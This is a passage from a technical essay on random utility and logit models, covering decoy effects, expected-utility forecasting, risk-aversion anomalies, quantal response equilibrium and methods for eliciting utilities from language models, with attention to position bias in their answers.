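In *The Limits of Attraction*, for example, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) asked people to choose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. Some people also saw a decoy, a 28% chance of winning $30, which is plainly worse than the $33 gamble. The decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%, although only one of 199 people picked the decoy.

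The decoy's effect disappeared when the chances appeared as shaded parts of a wheel instead of as numbers. The target's share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. In a choice between television sets, a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when a rating showed picture quality. When a photograph showed it instead, the share fell from 53% to 35%, though that fall didn't recur in a much larger online repeat.

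Frederick and colleagues found significant attraction effects in four of five comparisons that described the options only with numbers. They found none in 27 studies where people could taste, touch or see at least one feature, or read about it in words. They also failed to replicate several published results. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, published the same year, describes 91 further attempts across 23 kinds of product, with only 11 reliable effects. Huber and other defenders of the effect answered that it requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong preference between the other two options, and that many of the failed studies didn't meet these conditions.

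However, not all of the failed replications support regularity. In one study by Frederick and colleagues, people chose between two brands of bottled water, and the decoy was a third brand with an off-putting name. The target's share fell from 70% to 52%, while only 2% chose the decoy. The competitor's share must therefore have risen from 30% to 46%, which violates regularity just as the attraction effect does.

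Most decoy experiments used hypothetical choices, but Castillo (2019), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, paid 207 people according to the outcome of one of their 28 choices between gambles. One pair was an 80% chance of £7 and a 55% chance of £12.50, and the decoy for the first was a 75% chance of £6. Across four such pairs, decoys for the safer gamble raised its share by 5.3 percentage points, mostly because of one pair. Decoys for the riskier gamble raised its share by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

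Castillo also compared each person's choices when the decoy favoured one gamble with their choices when it favoured the other. On average, about 7% more people switched in the direction of the decoy than against it. In an earlier paid experiment by Kaisa Herne, the figure was 24%. People picked a decoy in only 10 of 5,794 choices, so under a random utility model the decoys should have had almost no effect on how often people chose each of the other two options.

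Jev exceeded the same limit. Adding an off-topic option typically moved the log-odds between the other two by 0.2 or slightly more, even when the added option received at most 0.1% of the probability. From even odds, that is a change of about 5 percentage points, whereas a random utility model allows at most 0.1 points.

Some models permit such effects. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), noticing the decoy brings the target to mind, so people who would have overlooked the target consider it. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) models people as ranking the options on each attribute and combining the rankings. A decoy that falls between the target and the competitor on one attribute pushes the competitor down a place in that attribute's ranking.

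For the regulator, a decoy matters most if she is nearly indifferent between two options and compares them by numbers in a table. A company might exploit this by submitting its preferred safety plan alongside a slightly worse version of it. The paid experiment suggests a shift of a few percentage points. The unpaid ones sometimes found 15 or more, but many attempts found no shift. An analyst who suspects a decoy can have the utilities estimated with the complete list in view, so that they include any influence from the decoy. Those utilities apply only to that list, so the analyst would need new ones if the company withdrew the inferior plan.

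## Options with uncertain consequences or other players

When the regulator approves an application, the plant may run safely or it may have an accident, and she has to decide before she knows which. The usual way to forecast such a choice is to give each action its expected utility, the average utility of its possible consequences, weighted by how likely the stakeholder thinks they are. The analyst then puts the expected utilities into the logit formula:

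EU_a = Σ_s π_s u(a, s) and P_a = exp(β EU_a) / Σ_b exp(β EU_b).

Here s ranges over the possible situations, π_s is the stakeholder's probability for situation s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome of action a in that situation. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fit this formula to language models' choices between lotteries. They warn against interpreting the fitted utilities before checking that they predict the choices.

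Suppose approval has a utility of 3 for the regulator if the plant runs safely and −7 if it has an accident, while rejection has a utility of 0. If she puts the chance of an accident at 10%, the expected utility of approval is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2. At β = 1, she approves with probability 0.881 when rejection is the only alternative. If she puts the chance of an accident at 30%, the expected utility of approval is 0 and she approves with probability 0.5.

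The analyst needs the regulator's beliefs here, even if they are wrong. An engineer who knows that the true chance of an accident is 2% would use that figure and forecast a 0.943 probability of approval, but the regulator will act on her own estimate.

The forecast also depends on who is uncertain. In the earlier example, where approval was worth either 4 or 0 more than rejection, only the analyst was unsure, and she forecast approval with probability 0.741. If the regulator herself doesn't know which value is right, she acts on the average gap of 2 and approves with probability 0.881. The analyst therefore averages utilities over the stakeholder's uncertainty before applying the logit formula, then averages the resulting probabilities over her own uncertainty about the stakeholder.

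### Two kinds of cardinal utility

Calculating an expected utility requires utilities of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from choices among lotteries. On their scale, the regulator's utilities of 2 for full approval, 1.5 for attaching conditions and 0 for rejection mean that she is indifferent between attaching conditions for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of full approval and a 25% chance of rejection, because 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The gaps between the utilities measure how she trades one risk against another.

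In utilities fitted to choice frequencies, the gaps measure how reliably the stakeholder chooses one option over another. At β = 1, for example, she chooses full approval over approval with conditions 62% of the time. Both scales are cardinal, but they may not agree.

When a comparison is easy, utilities fitted to choice probabilities can differ greatly from the utilities that describe choices between gambles. Suppose someone takes six cents over five cents 99% of the time, and $100 over six cents 99.99% of the time. The log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2, so the fitted utilities are 0 for five cents, 4.6 for six cents and 13.8 for $100. An analyst who used these to calculate expected utility would predict that the person is indifferent between six cents for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of $100 and five cents otherwise, but almost nobody would be. People reliably choose six cents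 over five because they can see at once that it is more, not because they care much about the extra cent.

The reverse step, from preferences among lotteries to choice frequencies, isn't automatic either. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) describes von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities as representations of preferences with no cardinal significance, so the gaps between expected utilities don't measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another. The theory only requires the preferred lottery to have the higher expected utility, and it still does after the analyst applies any increasing function to the expected utilities.

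One such function converts expected utility into a certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money the person likes as much as the lottery. For someone whose utility is the square root of money, an even chance of $9 or nothing has an expected utility of 1.5, compared with 1 for a sure $1. An even chance of $441 or nothing has an expected utility of 10.5, compared with 10 for a sure $100. Both gaps are 0.5, so a logit formula based on expected utility gives both choices the same probabilities. The gambles' certainty equivalents are $2.25 and $110.25, which exceed the sure amounts by $1.25 and $10.25. A logit formula based on certainty equivalents therefore makes the log-odds about eight times as large in the $100 choice as in the $1 choice. Both models imply the same preferences, so only data on how often people choose each option could show which model is better.

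An analyst who has estimated utilities from choices among sure options should ask at least one question about a gamble before using those utilities to calculate expected utility. Suppose the regulator can also refer the application to a board, which she thinks has an 80% chance of granting full approval and a 20% chance of rejecting it. If full approval has a utility of 2, conditions 1.5 and rejection 0, referral is worth 1.6, slightly more than conditions. But suppose someone who knows her says she would take such a gamble over conditions only if the chance of approval were at least 90%. Then conditions are worth 90% of 2, or 1.8, on the scale that applies to gambles, and she will attach conditions more often than she refers the case.

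### When more caution looks like more risk-taking

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) showed that, even with the right kind of utilities, putting expected utility into a logit formula can give a more risk-averse person a lower probability of choosing the safe option.

Economists often describe attitudes to risk with the function

u(x) = (1 − exp(−rx)) / r,

where x is an amount of money and r is the person's risk aversion. They call it constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change which gamble the person prefers. Suppose someone can have 1 for certain or an even chance of 3 or 0. A risk-neutral person prefers the gamble, which is worth 1.5 on average. At r = 0.48 the two options are equally good, and above that the person prefers the safe one. The table gives the logit probabilities at β = 1.

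| r | Utility of a sure 1 | Expected utility of the gamble | Gap | Probability of the safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.475 | 0.157 | 0.539 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.249 | 0.183 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.525 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.506 |

Someone with r = 20 would accept a sure payment of 0.035 in place of the gamble, yet the model predicts that this person would choose the gamble over a sure payment of 1 nearly half the time. This happens because no amount of money has a utility above 1/r. As r grows, the utilities all get closer to zero while the noise stays the same size, so choices depend more on the noise.

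This happens generally, and the proof is short. With independent noise from one distribution, the probability of the safe option rises and falls with its utility gap over the gamble. The gap is negative for people who like risk enough to prefer the gamble, and positive for people who are more cautious. But as r increases without limit, both utilities approach zero, so the gap must shrink again after becoming positive, and the probability of the safe option falls with it. Apesteguia and Ballester prove this for every pair of gambles that cautious and adventurous people rank differently, provided no payoff is below 1. Their proof also covers the other standard function, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), under which multiplying all payoffs by the same number doesn't change the person's preferences.

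The reversal can begin at ordinary levels of caution. One of their examples is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Under CRRA, a person with a coefficient of risk aversion above 0.19 prefers the sure $5, but the predicted probability of choosing it starts to fall once the coefficient passes 0.75. Larger payoffs lower this turning point towards 0.19.

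The anomaly also makes it hard to estimate risk aversion from choices. In the example with a sure 1, risk aversions of 1 and about 2.8 both give the safe option a probability of 0.539, so an analyst can't distinguish them from that frequency. No value of r raises the probability above 0.547 at β = 1. If someone takes the safe option 70% of the time, the analyst can fit this only by raising β.

In a 2015 working-paper version, Apesteguia and Ballester looked for these effects in choices that 253 Danish adults made between gambles. The group's estimated CRRA coefficient was 0.66 under the logit model of expected utility and 0.75 under a model without the anomaly. For the most cautious fifth, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The difference grows with caution, as the anomaly predicts, but this doesn't show that the lower figures are wrong, because nobody knows these people's true risk aversion.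 The logit model's β was also about 470 times as high for the cautious fifth as for the whole group, because it had to offset their smaller utility gaps.

### Letting the noise vary between people

An obvious repair is to fit a separate β for each person. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, found that this helps a good deal. Giving everyone in the Danish data the same β squeezed the estimates of individual risk aversion into a narrow range. With individual values of β, most estimates agreed with those from other models.

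But a β that suits one size of payoff may not suit another. Sung and Wincelberg give the example of Anne and Bob, who have CRRA coefficients of 0.8 and 0.3. Anne is more cautious and her choices are less noisy, with a noise variance of 0.5 against his 1. Offered a sure $10 or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the sure amount 65% of the time and Bob 62%. When the payoffs are tripled, the model gives 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob. Tripling the payoffs multiplies Anne's utility gap by 3^0.2, or 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or 2.16, so at high enough stakes Bob must become more likely than Anne to take the sure amount.

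Sung and Wincelberg prove that for any two people with different CARA or CRRA coefficients, some choice between a safer and a riskier option produces such a reversal, whatever noise distribution the analyst gives each of them. This holds even if the amount of noise varies from one choice to the next, as long as it varies continuously. They cite an experiment David Bruner published in 2017, in which more risk-averse people were less likely to choose the riskier of two gambles with the same average payoff, the opposite of a reversal.

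Keffert and Schweizer defend the standard model in one respect. Suppose one gamble pays 4 or 10, and another pays 4, 9 or 12. An extremely cautious person looks almost only at the worst outcome, which is 4 in both, and so hardly cares which gamble to take, while a moderately cautious person may care more. In this case, a choice probability that falls back towards one half as caution increases is correct. The defence doesn't apply to the choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0, because the worst outcomes differ and the sure 1 is ever more attractive to more cautious people.

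### Other remedies and their costs

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend adding the noise to the risk parameter, r, instead of to the utilities. Each time the person chooses, r varies slightly, and they pick the better option for that value. In the example, they choose the safe option whenever r is above 0.48. A more cautious person has a higher typical r and so exceeds 0.48 more often, which means the probability of choosing the safe option can only rise as caution increases.

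Nathaniel Wilcox proposed another solution, contextual utility, in 2011. The analyst divides the utility gap between two gambles by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes in either gamble. In the example, these outcomes are 3 and 0. As r grows, the difference between their utilities shrinks along with the gap, so the ratio doesn't approach zero.

A third method uses the gap between certainty equivalents. The next table applies each method to the same choice, with logistic noise and a precision of 1. The methods measure precision in different units, so only the direction within a column is meaningful.

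| r | Noise on r | Contextual utility | Certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.627 | 0.541 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.591 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.724 |

If the noise affects only the risk-aversion coefficient r, the model gives zero probability to any option that is worse than another at every level of risk aversion, such as a sure 1 when a sure 2 is available. People sometimes choose such options, so the analyst has to add a lapse rate (Apesteguia and Ballester call it a tremble). Under CRRA, the model also gives the same probabilities for a choice over a few dollars and for the same choice with every payoff a million times as large. A regulator's options differ in many ways besides risk, so noise on r would explain little of her behaviour.

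Contextual utility works reliably only for simple gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester give a counterexample with payoffs of 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100. The safer gamble pays 50 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0 or 100 with equal probability. The riskier one pays 10 or 90 with probability 0.4 each, and 0 or 100 with probability 0.1 each. Under CRRA, the safer gamble's advantage falls from 9.3% of the utility range at a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.7 to 7.6% at 0.9, so the more cautious person chooses it less often. Dividing by the range also makes the forecast sensitive to extreme outcomes. In a longer list of options, one with a small chance of ruin could widen the range so much that choices among the rest would look random.

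Certainty equivalents avoid the anomaly when one of the options is a sure amount. Keffert and Schweizer show that under CARA they also work for the pairs of risky gambles where we should expect caution to matter more and more. They also find that under CRRA certainty equivalents can fail even for some standard gambles in the experimental literature. Certainty equivalents also require outcomes that the stakeholder can compare with money, and a regulator deciding whether to risk an accident may be unable to make that comparison.

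Sung and Wincelberg prefer to change the utility function. For example, they suggest modeling everyone's utility as a mixture of the same two CARA functions, with more cautious people giving more weight to the more risk-averse function. Reversals can still occur with these utilities if the more cautious person's choices are also much noisier, but the utilities no longer make them inevitable.

For a single stakeholder with fixed utilities and a β fitted to similar decisions, the anomaly does little harm. It becomes a serious problem when the analyst is unsure of the stakeholder's risk aversion and averages over several values of r with one β. Suppose she thinks that r is equally likely to be 1 or 20. The logit model of expected utility then gives the safe option a probability of only 0.52, while the certainty-equivalent model gives 0.66. Unless she refits β for each value of r, the draws with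 the strongest preference for safety will predict nearly random choices.

### When the result depends on someone else

Often the uncertain consequence is another person's decision. Suppose regulators in two neighbouring countries are each considering whether to investigate the same company. A regulator who investigates alone gains 2, but if both investigate, they get in each other's way and each loses 1. Waiting is worth 0 whatever the other does. If the other regulator investigates with probability p, investigating beats waiting by

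2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

Given a belief about p, the forecast works as before. If our regulator thinks her neighbour will investigate with probability 0.3, the gap is 1.1 and she investigates with probability 0.75 at β = 1. Adversarial risk analysis handles opponents this way.

When the analyst has no information about beliefs, one option is to assume that they are correct. This is the idea of quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player responds to the others' choice probabilities through a random utility model, and those probabilities are themselves the result of such responses. With logit noise, the probability p_ia that player i takes action a has to satisfy

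p_ia = exp(β ū_ia(p)) / Σ_b exp(β ū_ib(p))

for every player and action at once, where ū_ia(p) is the expected utility of action a when the other players choose with the probabilities in p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side returns the same p.

For two identical regulators who behave alike, the condition is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2 − 3p))).

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so exactly one value of p solves the equation. At β = 1, p is about 0.571. The gap is then 2 − 3 × 0.571 = 0.287, and the logit formula turns a gap of 0.287 back into 0.571.

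In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds to the others' behaviour without error, by choosing a best response. If both regulators randomise in the same way, they must be indifferent between investigating and waiting, so 2 − 3p = 0 and p is 0.667. Adding noise to their choices moves this probability towards one half.

| β | Probability of investigating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.599 |
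| 5 | 0.631 |
| 20 | 0.656 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.667 |

An analyst can try to find the solution by starting with a guess and applying the formula repeatedly. At β = 1, a guess of 0.5 leads to 0.622, then 0.533, then 0.599, and the values slowly converge to 0.571. At β = 2, they swing further apart because the game has other equilibria in which the two regulators behave differently from each other. In one of them, the first regulator investigates 96% of the time and the second 15%. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur, so the analyst needs some other reason to favor one, such as a history of one country taking the lead.

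Correct beliefs are a strong assumption for a decision made once. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer let players differ in precision, and in one version players systematically underestimate how sharply the others respond to payoffs. If our regulator has a β of 1 but thinks her neighbour decides by tossing a coin, she investigates with probability 0.622 instead of 0.571. A model can also give noise to only some players. In Artola Velasco and colleagues' model of the language-model market, customers can choose by the logit formula while providers maximise their profits exactly.

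The problem with risk aversion also arises in games. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that the players' expected utilities enter the same formula, so for given beliefs, a very cautious player can again have a higher predicted probability of taking the riskier action than a less cautious player.

### Testing quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium became popular because it fitted behaviour in laboratory games much better than Nash equilibrium. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) objected that a good fit may mean very little. If the analyst is free to choose the noise distribution, the theory can reproduce any behaviour in any game with finitely many actions, so no observation of a single game could refute it.

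A version of their construction works for the two regulators. Suppose each investigates 90% of the time, even though investigating is then worse than waiting by 0.7. Let the noise in the utility of investigating be +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, so that it averages zero, and let waiting have no noise. With probability 0.9, the noise turns the gap of −0.7 into +0.3, and the regulator investigates. So 90% is a quantal response equilibrium, and noise chosen in the same way would produce any other figure between 0 and 100%. Haile and colleagues prove that this freedom remains if the analyst requires the noise terms either to be independent of one another or to all have the same distribution, but not both.

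Most applications do impose both, usually by assuming logit noise. An action with a lower expected utility then can't be the more likely one, so the regulators' 90% would refute the model. But a suitable β would fit any probability from 0.5 up to 0.667. If the regulators investigated 60% of the time, for example, a β of about 2 would match this, and the match would be no evidence for the theory.

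Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an early draft of the objection. They proposed to put conditions directly on how choice probabilities respond to expected utilities, without specifying any noise:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- The probabilities change smoothly with the expected utilities.
- An action becomes more likely if its expected utility rises and the others stay the same.
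- An action with a higher expected utility is more likely than one with a lower expected utility.

These conditions have testable consequences. The last one rules out the regulators' 90% without assuming logit. The third is useful when the payoffs change. If investigating becomes worth 1 more whatever the neighbour does, and the regulators respond to utility gaps as before, both must investigate more often. Under logit at β = 1, the probability of investigating rises from 0.571 to 0.707.

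Haile and colleagues accept that the conditions can be tested, but note that the last condition fails for some reasonable kinds of noise. For example, nested logit can violate it because two near-duplicates can each be less likely to be chosen than a worse option that has no duplicate. Haile and colleagues report that Goeree and colleagues thought such violations were rare in practice.

Both sides agree that the real test is to compare games. The analyst has to assume that the noise stays the same when the payoffs change, and can then check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed such a test, which doesn't require a particular noise distribution. The simplest version compares one player's behaviour in two games. For each action, it multiplies the change in expected utility by the change in choice probability,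 then adds the products. If the theory holds, the sum can't be negative.

The evidence from such comparisons is mixed. Haile and colleagues cite one study in which a single noise distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs, and others in which it did not, apparently because the size of the noise depends on the stakes. Many papers avoid the problem by estimating a new β for each game. A forecaster can't do this, because they have to set β before the decision is made.

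## Eliciting utilities from a language model

An analyst who elicits utilities from a language model first has to decide whose utilities she wants. If the model will make the choice, for example as an agent that spends a company's budget, she needs the model's own utilities and asks which options it prefers. If she is forecasting the regulator, she asks the model to answer as the regulator would. The questions and arithmetic can be the same in both cases, but the utilities the model gives for the regulator are guesses about someone else, and they can be wrong even when its answers are consistent.

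### Ways of asking

Numerical ratings take the fewest questions. The analyst asks the model to rate each option from 0 to 100, so ten options need ten answers. As with an expert's ratings, the numbers have no known relation to the noise, so she has to get β from another source. If the model rounds to the nearest ten, the ratings also can't distinguish options with similar utilities.

In a forced choice, the analyst shows the model two options and requires it to name one. Ten options make 45 pairs, and the analyst has to repeat each question to estimate how often the model picks each option. But those frequencies show how large each utility gap is relative to the noise.

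A single ranking from the model gives many comparisons. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method that uses rankings to help someone choose under uncertainty, such as a farmer deciding which fruit to plant. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the farmer's revenue and rates how likely each factor's possible values are. A program then draws combinations of a fruit and a possible future, and the model ranks these in batches of 32 according to the farmer's goal. Each ranking becomes a set of pairs in which the higher item beats the lower one, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pairs gives every combination a utility. The method recommends the fruit with the highest expected utility.

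The 496 pairs in a ranking of 32 items aren't independent evidence. Pairs from one ranking can never contradict each other, so a single ranking contains almost no information about noise. Contradictions appear only when two batches share items and rank them differently. *DeLLMa* uses the fit only to find the best action, so it doesn't require an estimate of the noise, but the precision implied by such a fit isn't a reliable basis for choice probabilities.

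The lower places in a ranking may also mean little. When the task was to pick a stock, Liu and colleagues got better results by using only the comparisons won by the top item in each batch. They suspected that the model could identify a favourite but made up the order of the rest. With fruit, using all the pairs worked better. Three models' preferences matched human judgments of the same pairs 65 to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues made those judgments themselves, rather than getting them from the farmer, and agreed with one another 77.5% of the time.

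The fourth method describes each option by a few attributes and estimates how much weight each attribute gets. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios that differed only in expected return (μ) and standard deviation (σ), both in percent. They assumed the utility function

V = μ − c(μ² + σ²),

where a higher c means more aversion to risk. They then estimated c and a scale κ, which plays the part of β when the sampling temperature is 1.

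Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The value of μ² + σ² is 125 for the first and 544 for the second, so the second portfolio's utility is higher by 7 − 419c. Google's Gemma 4 had a c of 0.0045 and a κ of 1.48, which gives a probability of over 99.9% that it chooses the second portfolio. Mistral's Ministral 3 had a c of 0.0114 and a κ of 0.098, which gives 55%. The second portfolio has the higher utility for both models, and the probabilities differ mainly because of κ.

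Unlike separate utilities for each option, attribute weights apply to portfolios the model has never seen, but they require the utility function to have the right form. The formula explained 89 to 98% of the variation in the log-odds of the seven models whose internal scores Buchanan and Foster could read. When they drew the pairs at random instead of choosing the most informative ones, it explained 48 to 71%, although the estimates of c hardly changed. A regulator's decisions would be harder than a portfolio to reduce to two numbers.

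### From pairwise answers to utilities

Suppose a language model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time, with the same number of answers for each pair. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their utilities.

| Pair | Observed share | Log-odds | Fitted gap | Fitted share |
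|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.847 | 0.835 | 69.7% |
| B over C | 80% | 1.386 | 1.374 | 79.8% |
| A over C | 90% | 2.197 | 2.209 | 90.1% |

The first two log-odds add up to 2.234, but the third is 2.197, so no set of utilities fits all three exactly. A least-squares fit spreads the discrepancy of 0.036 equally, subtracting 0.012 from each of the first two gaps and adding 0.012 to the third. With C at zero, the utilities are about 2.21 for A and 1.37 for B. Maximum likelihood gives more weight to the pairs closer to 50–50 and produces 2.22 for A and 1.38 for B.

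These utilities already include the precision, so the analyst forecasts with β = 1. If the model had to choose among all three options, the logit formula would give probabilities of 65% for A, 28% for B and 7% for C.

Unanimous answers, like the regulator's 20 approvals in a row, give only a lower limit on the gap. The analyst learns more from closer comparisons, such as A with B and B with C, whose gaps she can add. According to Buchanan and Foster, the information in one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. An answer about an evenly matched pair therefore contains about five times as much information as one about a pair that splits 95 to 5.

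### The procedure of Mazeika and colleagues

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues published *Utility Engineering*, the best-known large study of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact, and elicited utilities for them from 23 language models. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which of the two implied states of the world it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B".

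The researchers asked each question in both orders, so that each outcome appeared once as option A and once as option B. In most experiments they put each prompt to the model ten times at a temperature of 1, which makes 20 answers per pair. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so covering them all would take about 2.5 million answers from every model. Instead, the researchers let the early answers determine which pairs to ask about next:

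1. Choose a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and collect the answers.
2. Fit a Thurstonian model, with a separate mean and variance for each outcome.
3. Look through the pairs not yet used for outcomes that have similar fitted means and have appeared in few comparisons so far.
4. Ask about a batch of these pairs, fit the model again, and return to step 3.

For the same number of questions, this method predicted the models' preferences more accurately than choosing pairs at random, because close pairs contain the most information. The researchers also describe an optional last step, which fills in some of the missing pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions and then refits the model. An analyst who wants to know how noisy the choices are should skip this step, because it treats predictions as answers.

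The resulting utilities have no natural unit. To predict a choice between two outcomes, the analyst puts both means and both variances into the normal formula. She can't just put the means into the logit formula with β = 1.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they changed the temperature, translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". The mean utilities correlated strongly throughout, at over 0.99 for the changes in temperature. But a correlation stays the same if every utility doubles, so these tests don't show that the precision was stable. And with outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact, two sets of utilities can correlate strongly while disagreeing about most of the close comparisons.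 The tests also don't measure coherence, which is how well a single utility function fits a model's answers.

### Answering as someone else

To get another person's utilities, Mazeika and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages this way, then compared the fitted utilities. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's.

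The range shows that the model gives different answers for different people, and similar answers for political allies. It doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because the researchers didn't compare them with anything the politicians had chosen. A model given only each politician's party and reputation could produce much the same pattern. The 0.98 could even reflect stereotyping, if the real Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez differ on questions that the model answers the same way for both. Testing whether such simulations predict real people's choices would require data on those people.

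The description of the person also affects the answers. Mazeika and colleagues simulated ordinary citizens as well, with ages, jobs, incomes and home states from US census data, and assigned each one at random to one of the two main parties. Their prompt told the model not to assume that Democrats hold far-left views or that Republicans hold moderate ones. Both instructions contain assumptions about what voters want, and the utilities will partly reflect them. An analyst who calls the regulator "cautious" in the prompt will probably get cautious utilities. It is safer to give the model her past decisions and public statements than to describe her character.

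### Order effects

Language models often favour an option because of its label or its place in the list. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" regardless of which one was option A. In the procedure above, it would pick the money in all ten trials that list the money first and in none of the ten that list it second. The average is 50%, so the fitted utilities of the two options are equal.

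Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the right result, because always answering "A" indicates indifference when the model has to pick an option. Their evidence comes from varying the amount of money. In both orders, GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The order mattered only for amounts in between, where one would expect the model to be close to indifferent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern with "B". Across many models, utilities also predicted held-out choices markedly better when they were fitted after averaging the two orders.

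But a constant bias toward option A would produce the same evidence. Suppose listing an option as A adds 3 to its log-odds of being chosen, whatever the options are. Then the model will nearly always answer "A" when the utility gap is well below 3 in either direction, and will choose the same option in either order when the gap is well above 3. Averaging would also improve the predictions here, because it cancels the bias. So the constant "A" at $3,000 shows that the gap is small compared with the bias, but not that it is zero.

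Averaging the answers makes modest preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose the true gap is 1 in favour of the money and the bias is again 3.

| Order | Log-odds of answering "A" | Probability of choosing the money |
|---|---|---|
| Money is option A | 3 + 1 = 4 | 98.2% |
| Money is option B | 3 − 1 = 2 | 11.9% |
| Average of the probabilities | | 55.1% |

A share of 55.1% corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.2. Buchanan and Foster correct this kind of bias better by taking half the difference between the two log-odds, which gives the true gap, (4 − 2)/2 = 1. This works even if the bias varies between pairs, as long as swapping the two options doesn't change it. But it requires accurate probabilities. With ten answers per order, the model would probably choose the money all ten times in the first order, making the estimated log-odds infinite.

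Buchanan and Foster also tested for position bias by giving seven models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counting how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% of pairs that the fitted utility function rated as equal. In the main text, they say that the bias appears only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequences. The 14% result contradicts this, because those portfolios differed and their order determined which one the model bought.

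The adaptive procedure concentrates on pairs of outcomes with similar utilities, where the order of the options affects the model's choice most. If an analyst didn't ask about each pair in both orders, much of the data would reflect the model's bias toward the option labeled A.

Asking the model to reason before it answers doesn't remove position bias. Buchanan and Foster tried this with four models, and the bias grew in all of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. Its choices also became less random, but even after dividing by κ to allow for this, the bias was about three times as large as before.

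### What a forced choice leaves out

A forced choice doesn't let the model refuse, ask for more information or answer that the options can't be compared. A person asked to choose between a kayak and a fall in global poverty might find the question absurd but tick a box anyway. Their answer would then have little to do with what they would do in a real situation, and the same may be true of a model's answer.

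A random utility model deals with part of this problem. If a language model has no preference and answers at random, or always answers "A", its choices average to 50–50 across the two orders, and the fit correctly shows no preference. But forced answers can also follow a consistent rule, such as picking the outcome with the more pleasant wording. They would then agree with one another and fit a utility function well, even if the language model would decline to rank the outcomes if allowed to. In that case the forced-choice format has created the preference, which can't be detected from how well the utility function fits.

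The wording of the question can cause a similar problem. Asking which state of the world the model prefers could mean asking which one it would bring about or which one would be more welcome news, and the answers can differ. A person might be more pleased to hear that they had won $30 than that a stranger had recovered from an illness, yet still give up the $30 to cure the stranger. It is also unclear who "you" refers to in the outcome "You receive a kayak". If the model answers as a typical person would, the estimated utilities will not be the model's own.

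One check is to add "no preference" as a third answer and see which preferences remain. Another is to describe the decision and its consequences in full instead of asking about states of the world. To forecast what the regulator will do, the analyst can list the regulator's actual options, including postponement.

### Reading choices from token probabilities

If the model has to answer with a single token, the analyst may not need to repeat the question. Token probabilities follow the logit formula, with the model's scores u as utilities and 1/T as the precision, where T is the sampling temperature. Buchanan and Foster prove that a single-token answer is therefore formally a choice in a random utility model with Gumbel noise. The log-odds of "A" over "B" are (u_A − u_B)/T, and the analyst can read them from one run of the model. Measuring a probability of one in a thousand by repeated sampling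 would take thousands of answers. The analyst does have to add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "A" with and without a leading space.

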